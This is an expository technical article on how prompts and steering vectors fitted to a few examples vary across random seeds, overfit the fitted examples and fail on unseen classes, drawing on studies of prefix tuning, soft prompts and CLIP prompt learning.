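# Instability and overfitting of prompts optimized on a few examples, compared with steering vectors

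## What is fitted to the examples, and how failure is measured

Prompt optimization and activation steering change what a language model writes without changing the model itself. Prompt optimization automatically searches for text, or numbers that take the place of text, to put before the user's input. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it processes text. Both can work from a handful of examples, sometimes fewer than ten. With so few, the result may depend on the random numbers used in the search, perform much worse after a small edit, or fit the examples rather than the task. Researchers first documented these failures for prompts, and have since asked whether steering vectors built from equally small samples share them.

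### A style in eight pairs

Suppose a town council's press office has a house style. A department sends the draft "The library will be closed on Monday owing to repairs to the heating system", and the office prints "No library on Monday. The boiler needs mending." Another draft, "The council has approved an increase of four per cent in the road maintenance budget", becomes "Four per cent more for roads. The council has agreed." An editor could collect eight such pairs in a few minutes, but it is harder to describe what they have in common. "Be brief and put the news first" is true of all eight, but also of a telegram or a tabloid headline.

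Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) argue in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* that style is hard to describe because word choice, sentence rhythm, organization and perspective act together, and a verbal summary oversimplifies them. In their tests, a model simply told to imitate a writing sample scored high on style, but it did so by copying the sample's wording.

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, measured how much better examples can work than descriptions. Sixteen people supplied demonstrations for an email-writing task, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on fewer than ten at a time. The fine-tuned model's win rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than that of the participants' own prompts and 23.9 points higher than that of a model with the demonstrations pasted into its prompt. Most of the 27.9-point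 margin therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and only a few points from giving demonstrations instead of descriptions.

### Four things to fit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A series of layers then transforms these lists. The lists that each layer produces are its activations, and the model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The weights, which are the numbers that define the embeddings and the layers, do not change in anything that follows. The press office example uses a model of ordinary size, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers in each embedding and each activation.

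A soft prompt is a row of trainable vectors placed before the embeddings of the draft, where the embeddings of a written instruction would otherwise stand. Write aᵢ for the i-th draft, bᵢ for its house version and P for the soft prompt. Training starts from some initial P and lowers the loss

L(P) = −Σᵢ log Pr(bᵢ | P, aᵢ)

by gradient descent, that is, by many small changes to P in the direction that makes the eight house versions more probable. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed this form of the method. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers make 20,480 free numbers; the hundred vectors of their default setting make 409,600. The random seed fixes the starting values and the order in which the optimizer meets the examples. Starting values mattered a good deal in their smaller models, where random numbers did worse than embeddings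 of common words or of the class labels, and the difference vanished in the largest one, with 11 billion weights. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, still list slow convergence and dependence on the starting values and the learning rate among the method's weaknesses.

Prefix tuning trains a soft prompt with vectors at every layer. Each position has two vectors per layer, the "key" and "value" that later tokens attend to, so a prefix of ten positions has about 2.6 million trainable numbers in the example model. Li and Liang, who introduced prefix tuning in 2021, reported that training these numbers directly is unstable, so they generate the prefix by passing a smaller trainable matrix through a neural network.

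An optimized token string must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings. Programs such as AutoPrompt search these strings by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that raise the score. The result is often gibberish. The random seed can affect the starting string, the candidate swaps and the examples used for scoring at each step.

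A prompt optimizer searches through readable text instead. A language model drafts an instruction, a program scores it on the eight pairs, and the model rewrites the best versions for another round. The final prompt might run to sixty tokens and include instructions such as "Open with the news as a fragment. Give the reason in a second short sentence." Sixty tokens allow far more combinations than ten, but the language model proposes only fluent instructions, which are a tiny fraction of those combinations. The result depends partly on chance because the model samples its rewrites at random. But an editor at the press office can read and correct the final prompt.

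The last candidate, a steering vector, leaves the input alone and changes the activations. The simplest recipe gives a mean-difference vector. Run the model on each draft and each house version, record the activation h at one chosen layer, and average the differences:

v = (1/8) Σᵢ [h(bᵢ) − h(aᵢ)]

While the model writes, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The draft and the house version should share their content, so subtracting one from the other should leave only the style. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built vectors of this kind from users' own texts and neutral versions that another model had written. For the press office, computing the vector's 4,096 numbers takes sixteen passes through the model and no gradient descent. Once the pairs are fixed, the computation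 uses no random seed.

A steering vector still requires choosing a layer, a strength α and the token whose activation is recorded. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer and strength using validation data. They found that the middle and later layers worked best and that too large an α disrupted the text. Thirty-two layers and five strengths would already make 160 combinations, and the press office has no validation data unless it sets aside some of its eight pairs. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the text, while *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that averages over all tokens of the answer. In the multiple-choice setting of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the positive and negative inputs differ only in the answer token at the end.

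A trained steering vector has the same 4,096 free numbers, but gradient descent sets them, using a loss like the one for the soft prompt. The result therefore depends again on the random seed, through the starting values and the order of the examples. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes difference-based from optimization-based steering. A soft prompt of a single vector would also have 4,096 free numbers, so if steering vectors generalize better than prompts, their size alone cannot be the reason.

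### Five measures of failure

All five measures use a score. The model rewrites each of 200 new drafts twice, once with the fitted prompt or vector and once with only a bare request to rewrite. An editor picks the version closer to the house style, and a tie counts as half a win. The score is the percentage of wins for the fitted prompt or vector, so a prompt that changes nothing scores 50. The scores below are invented.

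Seed variance is the spread of test scores when only the random seed of the optimization changes. Five seeds on the same eight pairs give 81, 64, 78, 59 and 73. The mean is 71, and the standard deviation, which is how papers usually report the spread, is 9.3 points. Someone who ran only the first seed would report 81. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviews 415 papers that deal with such randomness and warns that a new seed can reverse the ranking of two methods. Of the 415 papers, 254 acknowledge the problem without investigating it further.

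Sample sensitivity is the spread when another sample of the same size replaces the fitted examples. Four different sets of eight pairs, each with the same seed, give 71, 58, 75 and 60, a standard deviation of 8.3. Experiments often change the seed and the sample together, and then the two effects mix. If S is the score and D the set of fitted examples, the total variance splits as

Var(S) = Var_D(E[S | D]) + E_D(Var[S | D])

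The first term is the variance due to the sample, and the second is the average variance due to the seed. A mean-difference vector has no seed, so its second term is always zero, and comparing seed variance alone is unfair to methods that use a seed.

Edit sensitivity is the change in score when someone deletes, replaces or moves a token of the finished prompt. For example, if a ten-token string scores 74 but scores 52 without its third token, that deletion lowers the score by 22 points. Averaging the change over all ten deletions gives one number for the whole string. An edit can also raise the score. Li and colleagues describe XPrompt, a pruning method for soft prompts, whose developers found that some of the trained vectors lowered performance. A steering vector has no tokens to edit, so the nearest equivalents are changing its strength or adding a little noise.

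The generalization gap is the score on the fitted examples minus the score on new ones. A prompt that wins on all eight fitted drafts and on 71 per cent of the new ones has a gap of 100 − 71 = 29 points. If the new drafts are also notices about closures and budgets, the gap measures overfitting to the eight fitted drafts. Letters of condolence from the mayor would be out-of-distribution, meaning a different kind of input from the fitted examples, and a lower score on them may have other causes.

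Transfer to another model is the score that a prompt or vector keeps when it is used on a model other than the one it was fitted on. If a string scores 74 on the old model and 55 on the new one, where a fresh search would have reached 76, the loss is 19 points against the old score and 21 against a refit. The second figure is fairer because the new model may be better or worse at the task in general. A readable prompt or a token string can go into any model that accepts text, but a vector of 4,096 numbers does not fit a model whose activations have 5,120.

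Ostermann and colleagues put repeated trials, varied inputs and shifts in operating conditions under a single heading, reliability. Separate measures are more useful here, because a method can do well on one of them for a bad reason:

| Method | Scores with five seeds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 51, 49, 50, 50 | 50 | 0.7 |
| B | 81, 64, 78, 59, 73 | 71 | 9.3 |

Method A's scores vary only one-thirteenth as much across seeds as method B's, because its prompts barely change the model's rewrites. If method A scores 50 on the eight fitted drafts as well as on the held-out ones, its generalization gap is zero. Yet method B's worst run beats method A's best by eight points. A low spread near chance level therefore doesn't show that a method is reliable, and a standard deviation means little without the mean and the chance level.

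Soft prompts have also failed consistently in a real experiment. Lester and colleagues tried them on versions of the T5 model that had only been trained to fill in gaps in text. On many tasks, the mid-sized versions scored 0 per cent because they never produced a valid answer; they copied pieces of the input or returned an empty string. The variance across three runs was low, so seed variance alone would not have revealed the failure.

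### Many prompts fit the same eight pairs

Both house versions quoted above have two sentences, open with a fragment and use at most ten words. Suppose the other six do too. Then the prompts "write two sentences", "open with a fragment" and "use at most ten words" each fit the form of all eight pairs. But when a department sends in 300 words about a school merger, the first prompt returns two sentences, the second a full-length notice with an abrupt opening, and the third a ten-word slogan. The pairs give no basis for choosing the version the editor had in mind.

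The general name for this is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, and compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The press office is worse off than this definition assumes, because its candidate prompts tie on the fitted examples and it may have no held-out texts to narrow them down. The eight house versions contain perhaps a hundred tokens in all, and each token puts roughly one condition on the 409,600 numbers of a long soft prompt. Fitting a short token string is also underspecified. Even if only one ten-token string in a billion billion reproduced all eight pairs, about 10²⁷ would remain.

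D'Amour and colleagues also describe how to recognize underspecification. If every run gets worse by the same amount on a new kind of input, the examples were probably a poor match for the use. If runs that had scored the same now score differently, the procedure was underspecified, and the seed determined behavior that the data had left open. The soft prompts of Lester and colleagues show something like this second pattern. Trained on questions about Wikipedia articles, they scored 94.8 on that dataset with a standard deviation of 0.1. On questions from school textbooks, the mean fell to 66.8 and the standard deviation rose to 2.9. On biomedical questions, however, the standard deviation was only 0.3.

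In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, adding a penalty for distance from the embeddings of an arbitrary text. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. The penalty pulled each soft prompt so close to its text that replacing every vector with the nearest vocabulary token reproduced the text almost word for word. Average accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, and the largest relative drop on any of the five tasks was 2.3 per cent. The nearest tokens to one soft prompt that solved a film-review task formed a line of computer code. Soft prompts near a correct description of the task did no better than those near irrelevant text. So, at least for GPT-2 on simple classification, good solutions are spread throughout the embedding space,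 and a good score gives little information about which one the optimizer has found. The experiment did not test whether these prompts behave differently on other kinds of input.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar case for steering vectors. When the strength α is small, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the matrix of first derivatives at input x. If J(x)v₀ = 0, adding v₀ to v has no effect, so v and v + v₀ are indistinguishable on that input. Because J(x) varies with the input, two vectors that have the same effect on eight drafts may have different effects on a ninth.

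Their experiments support the claim only in part. They computed mean-difference vectors from 50 pairs for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, added a random orthogonal vector of length one, and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. This is a weak test, because a random direction among thousands will mostly not affect whatever the output depends on. In a second experiment, they used the direction in which the activations from the same pairs vary most, and again found similar behaviour. For sentiment in one model, this vector and the mean-difference vector pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54). They interpret this as two different vectors producing the same effect, but the outputs would also be similar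 if neither vector changed sentiment much.

Even so, the second experiment shows that the vector depends on the formula as well as the pairs. The mean-difference formula has no random seed, so it returns the same vector from the same pairs every time. A different formula returns a different vector, and the pairs don't guarantee that either one captures the style.

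## Prefix tuning repeated with twenty random seeds

The best-documented case of seed variance in prompts comes from *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 model with about 125 million weights, on twelve English language-understanding tasks. They used twenty seeds per experiment on the eight tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, and ten on the other four. They chose prefix tuning because soft prompts at the input alone do poorly on models of this size. For comparison, they ran full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and three methods that train fewer parameters. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to the weight matrices, adapters are small trainable networks inserted into each layer, and BitFit trains only the model's additive constants.

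The smallest of the twelve datasets has 250 training examples, far more than the press office's eight. These results are still the natural place to start, because few other experiments on trained prompts use enough seeds to give a good measure of how much results vary between seeds.

### Spreads beside poor scores

The table gives the mean and standard deviation for six of the tasks. The model has to judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim (CB), choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect (COPA), identify what a pronoun refers to (WSC), judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and MNLI), and answer yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). The CB scores are F1, which penalizes both missed and false answers, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

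| Task | Training examples | Prefix tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 250 | 46.55 ± 5.74 | 70.00 ± 13.32 | 82.05 ± 9.62 |
| COPA | 400 | 55.35 ± 5.07 | 54.70 ± 3.36 | 66.40 ± 9.05 |
| WSC | 554 | 58.70 ± 4.69 | 63.46 ± 0.0 | 63.46 ± 0.0 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 57.36 ± 8.01 | 73.77 ± 3.17 | 69.69 ± 7.89 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 75.44 ± 0.47 | 78.75 ± 0.72 | 76.92 ± 1.33 |
| MNLI | about 393,000 | 86.30 ± 0.08 | 87.42 ± 0.20 | 86.96 ± 0.24 |

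All five methods vary across seeds on small datasets. On RTE, prefix tuning has a standard deviation of 8 points and a mean only 7 points above guessing. LoRA varies almost as much on the same task, and BitFit varies more, with a standard deviation of 10.77. On CB, full fine-tuning has more than twice the spread of prefix tuning. Across the four most variable tasks, a method's best and worst runs could differ by more than 30 points. Prefix tuning stands out for its low average over the twelve tasks, which is 74.68, compared with 79.37 for full fine-tuning and 80.32 for LoRA.

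Some of its smaller spreads mean little, for the reason method A illustrated earlier. COPA has 100 test questions with two options each. A model that guesses with a 55 per cent chance of being right on each question would score 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Prefix tuning scored 55.35 with a standard deviation of 5.07, so its variation across seeds on COPA may be no more than guessing would produce. On WSC, fine-tuning and LoRA have no spread, presumably because every run gave the more common of the two answers to every question, which is right for 66 of the 104 test questions, or 63.46 per cent.

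Chen and colleagues also cut the training sets of seven of the larger tasks to 500 examples. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, prefix tuning then scored 36.35 with a standard deviation of 1.51, while full fine-tuning scored 58.61 with a standard deviation of 6.21. The prefix runs had similar scores because hardly any had learned the task. With 5,000 examples, prefix tuning scored 77.78 with a standard deviation of 0.42.

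### Starting values, prompt length and training steps

Chen and colleagues gave the starting values and the order of the examples separate seeds to distinguish their effects. They trained on COPA twenty times while varying one, then the other, then both. For prefix tuning, the standard deviation was 5.13 when only the starting values changed, 4.97 when only the order changed and 5.07 when both changed.

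If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add up, and changing both would give a standard deviation of about 7.1. The shortfall shows how much depends on the particular combination. Write V_I for the variance due to the starting values alone, V_O for the variance due to the order alone, and V_IO for the part that depends on the pairing of the two. Changing the starting values gives V_I + V_IO, changing the order gives V_O + V_IO, and changing both gives V_I + V_O + V_IO. Hence

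V_IO = 5.13² + 4.97² − 5.07² = 25.3,

out of a total variance of 25.7. Fixing one of the two seeds would hardly have narrowed the spread. A model that guesses would produce the same pattern, however, since any change to the run would reshuffle its answers. LoRA is better evidence because it did learn something on COPA, and there the same sum attributes about two thirds of the variance to the pairing. All of these figures are rough, as twenty runs leave an uncertainty of about 16 per cent in each standard deviation.

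That uncertainty also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that methods with fewer trainable parameters are more stable. On COPA, prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 positions had standard deviations of 4.71, 5.07 and 5.24. These rise with prefix length, as the conclusion implies, but the half-point difference is well within the error of twenty runs, and the mean was close to chance at all three lengths. LoRA shows no clear trend (9.05, 8.99 and 9.24 from the smallest size to the largest). Only the adapters show a change that is hard to attribute to noise, with a standard deviation that rose from 3.42 to 5.42.

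Chen and colleagues also ran a better test of the finding about dataset size. They trained on 1,000 and on 2,000 examples of WiC, a task about word meanings, and plotted the standard deviation across twenty runs against the number of training steps, where a step is one update of the trainable numbers. The curves for the two sizes were nearly identical. In both, the spread rose while the runs were still learning and then fell. A second task, BoolQ, gave similar curves. Small datasets look unstable in the main table because every run makes at most fifty passes through its data, which is few steps for a small dataset. Prefix tuning learns slowly, so its spread takes longer to fall. For the press office, fifty passes through eight pairs in a single batch would be only fifty steps.

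The obvious remedy is to train for longer, but the best version of a prompt may occur while the spread is still high. Köksal, Schick and Schütze (2022), in *MEAL*, found lower accuracy after longer training with far fewer examples, only sixteen per class, or 32 for a yes-or-no task. They used hand-written prompts and updated the model's weights, so they did not test soft prompts. On RTE, runs trained on the same 32 examples differed by up to 23.5 points depending on the seed. They then replaced ten passes through the data with fifty, at a tenth of the step size. Averaged over five tasks, the standard deviation fell from 2.28 to 0.30 and accuracy fell from 71.8 to 71.1 per cent. With a single prompt instead of four, accuracy on a question-sorting task dropped from 81.3 to 74.0 per cent. The longer runs may have agreed partly because their much smaller steps kept them close to the original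 model.

Köksal and colleagues averaged the predictions of five runs, which raised mean accuracy to 72.8 per cent and halved the standard deviation to 1.12. This takes five times as much training, and each prediction requires running five models.

### Choosing the checkpoint on the test data

Earlier papers had reported that prefix tuning was about as good as full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to how the earlier researchers chose which version of a prompt to keep. Training usually saves a copy of the prompt, called a checkpoint, after every pass through the data, and the researcher keeps the one that scores best on a validation set. Because the public benchmarks withhold their test answers, several papers reported the score on the same validation set used to choose the checkpoint.

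To measure the effect, they split the RTE validation questions into two halves and always reported accuracy on the second half. They chose the checkpoint either on the first half, as they should, or on the second half itself. Over twenty runs, the mean accuracy of prefix tuning was 57.84 per cent when they chose on the first half and 67.19 per cent when they chose on the second. Full fine-tuning rose from 79.28 to 79.62 per cent and LoRA from 75.11 to 77.7 per cent.

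The error favours unstable methods. Each half has about 140 questions, so the accuracy of a checkpoint performing at chance has a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of several dozen such checkpoints can score well above chance by luck. The accuracy of a fine-tuned model changes less from one checkpoint to the next, so picking the best checkpoint inflates its score less. The standard deviation for prefix tuning also rose, from 4.85 to 11.37, so the gain was very uneven across runs.

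Selecting the best of several seeds adds to this. On most of the twelve tasks, the best prefix-tuning run came close to the best run of full fine-tuning. If the RTE scores in the table follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of twenty runs to score about 72 per cent, nearly the average of full fine-tuning and 15 points above the average of prefix tuning. Chen and colleagues say that earlier papers usually reported a single run or the best of several. They count Lester and colleagues among these, which is not quite fair, because Lester and colleagues give standard deviations over three runs for some of their results.

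### A sharp loss surface and three remedies

Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023), in *PTP*, proposed that the seed matters so much because the loss surface of a soft prompt is sharp. They trained prompts at every layer, shifted the embeddings of the input text slightly in two directions, and plotted the loss. The plot had many steep crests, so a small change in the input could raise the loss abruptly. On such a surface, two runs that process the examples in a different order could soon receive very different updates. The plot does not show this directly, because it varies the input and not the seed. Their main evidence for the link is that smoothing the surface reduces the variance across seeds.

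To smooth it, they follow each ordinary update with a second one on an altered copy of the same examples, with the correct answers unchanged. One version adds random noise to some input embeddings, and another blanks out random words. The strongest version searches for the small change to the embeddings that raises the loss most, then trains on the altered embeddings. With 32 training examples and five seeds, this version cut the variance on RTE from 1.89 to 0.35 and raised accuracy from 76.5 to 78.5 per cent. Random noise lowered the variance to 0.81, and blanking out words lowered it to 0.68. Average accuracy across the benchmark rose by 2.34 points.

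The size of the effect is uncertain for three reasons. In the runs with 32 examples, Chen, Huang and Cheng also updated the model's weights, so the spread reflects training of both the weights and the soft prompt. In the runs with full datasets, the weights stayed frozen and the variance fell on all eight tasks, but they used the whole validation set both to choose models and to report scores. Finally, the second update doubles the number of training steps per batch, which could by itself narrow the spread if the spread depends on the number of steps.

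The surface that Köksal and colleagues plotted looks quite different. They took two RTE runs trained on the same 32 examples, one with 71.5 per cent accuracy on new questions and one with 58.5, and computed the loss for mixtures of their weights. Both runs lay in one wide, flat region where the training loss was practically zero, and most of that region had poor accuracy on new questions. A rough surface can't explain why one run did worse, since both had fitted the examples. This is the underspecification described in the previous section, and smoothing would help only if it favoured some of the solutions that fit the examples equally well over others. Training on altered copies of the examples may do that, because a solution must then fit the altered inputs too.

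The second remedy changes how the prompt's numbers enter the model. Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Prompt Tuning*, passed each trainable vector Pᵢ through a small network φ and added the result to the original vector:

P′ᵢ = φ(Pᵢ) + Pᵢ

They trained φ together with the vectors, then kept only the finished P′. On T5-Base, a model with 220 million weights, the average over eight tasks rose from 62.5 to 65.2 with ten vectors and from 63.1 to 70.5 with a hundred. On T5-Large, with 770 million, the average rose by 2.7 points with ten vectors, but there was no gain with a hundred. Adding the original vector is essential, because a network without that term, like the one Li and Liang use for prefixes, lowered the ten-vector average on T5-Large from 68.7 to 61.2.

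Razdaibiedina and colleagues mostly report stability across settings that a researcher chooses, rather than across seeds. With the network, the average score changed by less than 2 points for learning rates between 0.01 and 10. When they trained on five examples per class, the network added about 7 points on average, but they ran only three seeds and compared the averages. Like the papers that Chen and colleagues criticized a year earlier, they report the best validation score of any checkpoint.

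A third remedy is to start from the embeddings of real vocabulary tokens. Lester and colleagues had found that this scored up to 10 points higher than starting from random numbers. With ten vectors on T5-Base, Razdaibiedina and colleagues measured an average gain of only 1.5 points over four tasks, although the gain was 4.5 on CB, the smallest. With their network, the difference fell to 0.3 on CB but grew from zero to 3.1 on RTE. Starting from vocabulary tokens seems to be an easy way to raise the mean. The comparison does not establish that it narrows the spread, because random draws from the vocabulary also vary with the seed.

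### Newer models and the limits of three seeds

RoBERTa-base is very small by current standards, and newer soft-prompt results are often steadier. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 32 vectors to make a language model rate a shop chatbot's replies as human annotators had. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. With Qwen 3.5 9B, which has nine billion weights, the standard deviation of alpha over three seeds was at most .015 for every combination of rating scale and starting values. With Llama 3.2 1B it reached .09, and one combination remained, in their words, "highly unstable".

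This does not carry over to a handful of examples, because Janusko and colleagues trained on 9,615 rated replies. The closest test of a large model with few examples comes from image recognition. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that soft prompts fitted to ten labelled images on a model with eight billion weights had a spread of 20 to 28 per cent across three seeds.

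Small models are not always erratic. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.7 points over three seeds for soft prompts on the 0.8-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.5, across four reading and arithmetic tasks, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 for LoRA. A much larger model can still vary between seeds when fine-tuned. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three LoRA runs on a model with 35 billion weights were identical except for the seed, but their accuracies differed by more than any change to the data or the training recipe had produced.

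Most of these studies use three seeds, which is too few to estimate the spread of scores well. The table assumes normally distributed scores and gives 95 per cent intervals in terms of s, the measured standard deviation. The last column gives the probability that no run fails when one seed in five leads to failure.

| Seeds | True standard deviation lies between | Error of the mean | Chance of seeing no failure |
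|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52s and 6.3s | ± 2.5s | 51% |
| 5 | 0.60s and 2.9s | ± 1.2s | 33% |
| 15 | 0.73s and 1.6s | ± 0.55s | 4% |
| 20 | 0.76s and 1.5s | ± 0.47s | 1% |

A single measurement of .015 from three seeds is therefore compatible with a true value of .09. The claim about Qwen 3.5 9B has more support, because it holds for three rating scales with two kinds of starting values each. If the true spread is about the same in all six cases, the six measurements together imply that it is below roughly .025. The .09 for Llama is harder to interpret, because it is the largest of several estimates and may be that high partly by chance.

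Three seeds are enough when the effect is far larger than the spread between seeds. On ratings of bias, a soft prompt raised the agreement of Qwen 3.5 0.8B from −.762 to .746, a change too large for any plausible seed variance to produce. Three seeds can also expose a false trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a fine-tuned model with seven billion weights was first trained with a single seed and seemed to improve steadily with more data, its error falling from .049 to .035. With three new seeds, the average error stayed between .0397 and .0407 at every data size, and the best size differed between seeds.

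It takes more runs to distinguish a method that is usually a little worse from one that occasionally fails. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning over fifteen seeds. In one comparison, ten of the fifteen LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. Most of the gap remained after removing the three best and three worst seeds of each method, so it was mainly due to the typical LoRA run being worse, rather than to a few bad runs. With three seeds per method, removing just the best and the worst would have left one run of each.

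## Soft prompts for image models tested on unseen classes

Chen and colleagues tested their prefixes on new examples that had the same possible answers as the training data. Image classification allows a harder test, because researchers can train a soft prompt on some classes and then test the model on classes that were not in the training data.

A model called CLIP makes this possible. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. To classify a photograph, a program puts each class name into a template, giving "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. The text encoder turns each of these texts into a vector wᵢ, the image encoder turns the photograph into a vector x, and the probability of class y is

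Pr(y | x) = exp(sim(x, w_y)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(x, wᵢ)/τ)

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant learned in training. Each wᵢ thus serves as the classifier's weights for one class, and adding a class requires only its name. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the words around the class name with trainable vectors, a method they called CoOp. In the version discussed here, four vectors with 2,048 numbers in all stand in for "a photo of a", and every class shares them. Gradient descent fits them to a few labelled images per class, while both encoders stay frozen.

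### Half the classes held back

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), a second paper by the same researchers, tested CoOp on eleven datasets, including pets, cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. The researchers split each dataset's classes into two halves and trained CoOp on 16 images from each class in one half, the fitted classes. They then tested it separately on new images from those classes and on images from the other half. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over the eleven datasets, with three runs for each trained prompt. The conditional version is the researchers' own remedy, described below.

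| Prompt | Fitted classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 |
| Conditional version | 80.47 | 71.69 |

CoOp was 13.4 points more accurate than the handwritten prompt on the fitted classes and 11.0 points less accurate on the unseen ones. On flowers, it raised accuracy from 72 to 98 per cent for the fitted species and lowered it from 78 to 60 per cent for the unseen ones.

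Accuracy on unseen classes fell on all eleven datasets. If the changes were noise, with rises and falls equally likely, this would happen once in 2,048 times. The handwritten prompt scored five points higher on the unseen classes than on the fitted ones, so the unseen classes were not harder in themselves.

CoOp overfitted to the classes rather than to the particular images. Zhou and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday objects, and tested it on four variants with different kinds of images, such as sketches. It beat the handwritten prompt on all four, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. In *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023) found that training CoOp on more images per class improved accuracy only on the fitted classes. With 4, 8 and 16 images per class, accuracy was 78.4, 80.7 and 82.6 per cent on the fitted classes, and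 68.0, 68.4 and 68.0 per cent on the unseen classes.

This happens because the training loss includes only the vectors wᵢ of the fitted classes. A prompt that separates "arrival gate" from "cathedral" therefore has a low loss regardless of where it places the vector for "wind farm", an unseen class.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoOp because CLIP's developers tuned the handwritten prompts using all the test classes, including those CoOp never saw. This may account for part of the 11-point loss. In another test, the model had to choose among fitted and unseen classes together, as it would in most real uses. The handwritten prompt scored 65.22 per cent and CoOp 65.55, so CoOp's gains on fitted classes and losses on unseen ones roughly cancelled out.

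### A prompt that depends on the image

Zhou and colleagues blamed the loss on CoOp's use of the same vectors for every image. In their conditional version, a small network h reads the image vector x and adds its output to each trained vector vₘ:

vₘ(x) = vₘ + h(x)

"Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models" argues that a prompt conditioned on each image describes that image instead of serving a particular set of classes. The conditional prompt recovered 8.5 of the 11 points that CoOp had lost on unseen classes relative to the handwritten prompt, but it still scored below the handwritten prompt on the unseen classes of seven datasets. The improvement did not come from the extra trainable parameters. Lengthening CoOp's prompt to sixty vectors, which gives it nearly as many parameters, lowered its unseen-class accuracy on ImageNet from 67.88 to 65.34 per cent, while the conditional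 prompt reached 70.43.

A later experiment casts doubt on their explanation. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that feeding the network fixed random noise instead of the image vector gave better results on both fitted and unseen classes. If the noise is the same for every image, h returns a constant and the prompt no longer depends on the image. The benefit may come from training the vectors through an extra network, which also helped in the residual method of Razdaibiedina and colleagues, or from other differences in the training procedure.

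### A penalty for moving away from the handwritten prompt

Yao and colleagues noticed that CoOp lost more accuracy on the unseen classes of a dataset the further it had moved the class vectors from those of the handwritten prompt. The dataset of textures had both the largest distance and the largest relative loss, 20.6 per cent. Their method, KgCoOp, adds a penalty on this distance to the training loss. It works as follows:

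1. Before training, put each of the N fitted class names into "a photo of a …", run the text encoder, and store the resulting vectors wᵢ⁰.
2. At each training step, run the text encoder on the trainable vectors followed by each class name, which gives wᵢ.
3. Compute the average squared distance D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − wᵢ⁰‖².
4. Add it to the ordinary classification loss with a weight λ, so that the total is L + λD, and update the trainable vectors to lower this total.

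With λ = 8 and 16 images per class, KgCoOp raised accuracy on unseen classes from CoOp's 67.99 per cent to 73.6 per cent, still 0.6 points below the handwritten prompt. Accuracy on the fitted classes fell from 82.63 to 80.73 per cent, so KgCoOp kept most of CoOp's 13-point gain over the handwritten prompt.

The penalty reduces accuracy more when the handwritten prompt suits the images badly. On satellite images, where the handwritten prompt scored only 56 per cent on the fitted classes, the penalty lowered CoOp's accuracy from 91.5 to 85.6 per cent. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, although it cut D from 0.18 to 0.006. Most of the distance that CoOp had moved the class vectors on ImageNet was therefore unnecessary for telling the fitted classes apart.

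Yao and colleagues report results for the value of λ that did best on the test classes, which could make KgCoOp look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because the combined score for fitted and unseen classes hardly changed between λ = 4 and λ = 10.

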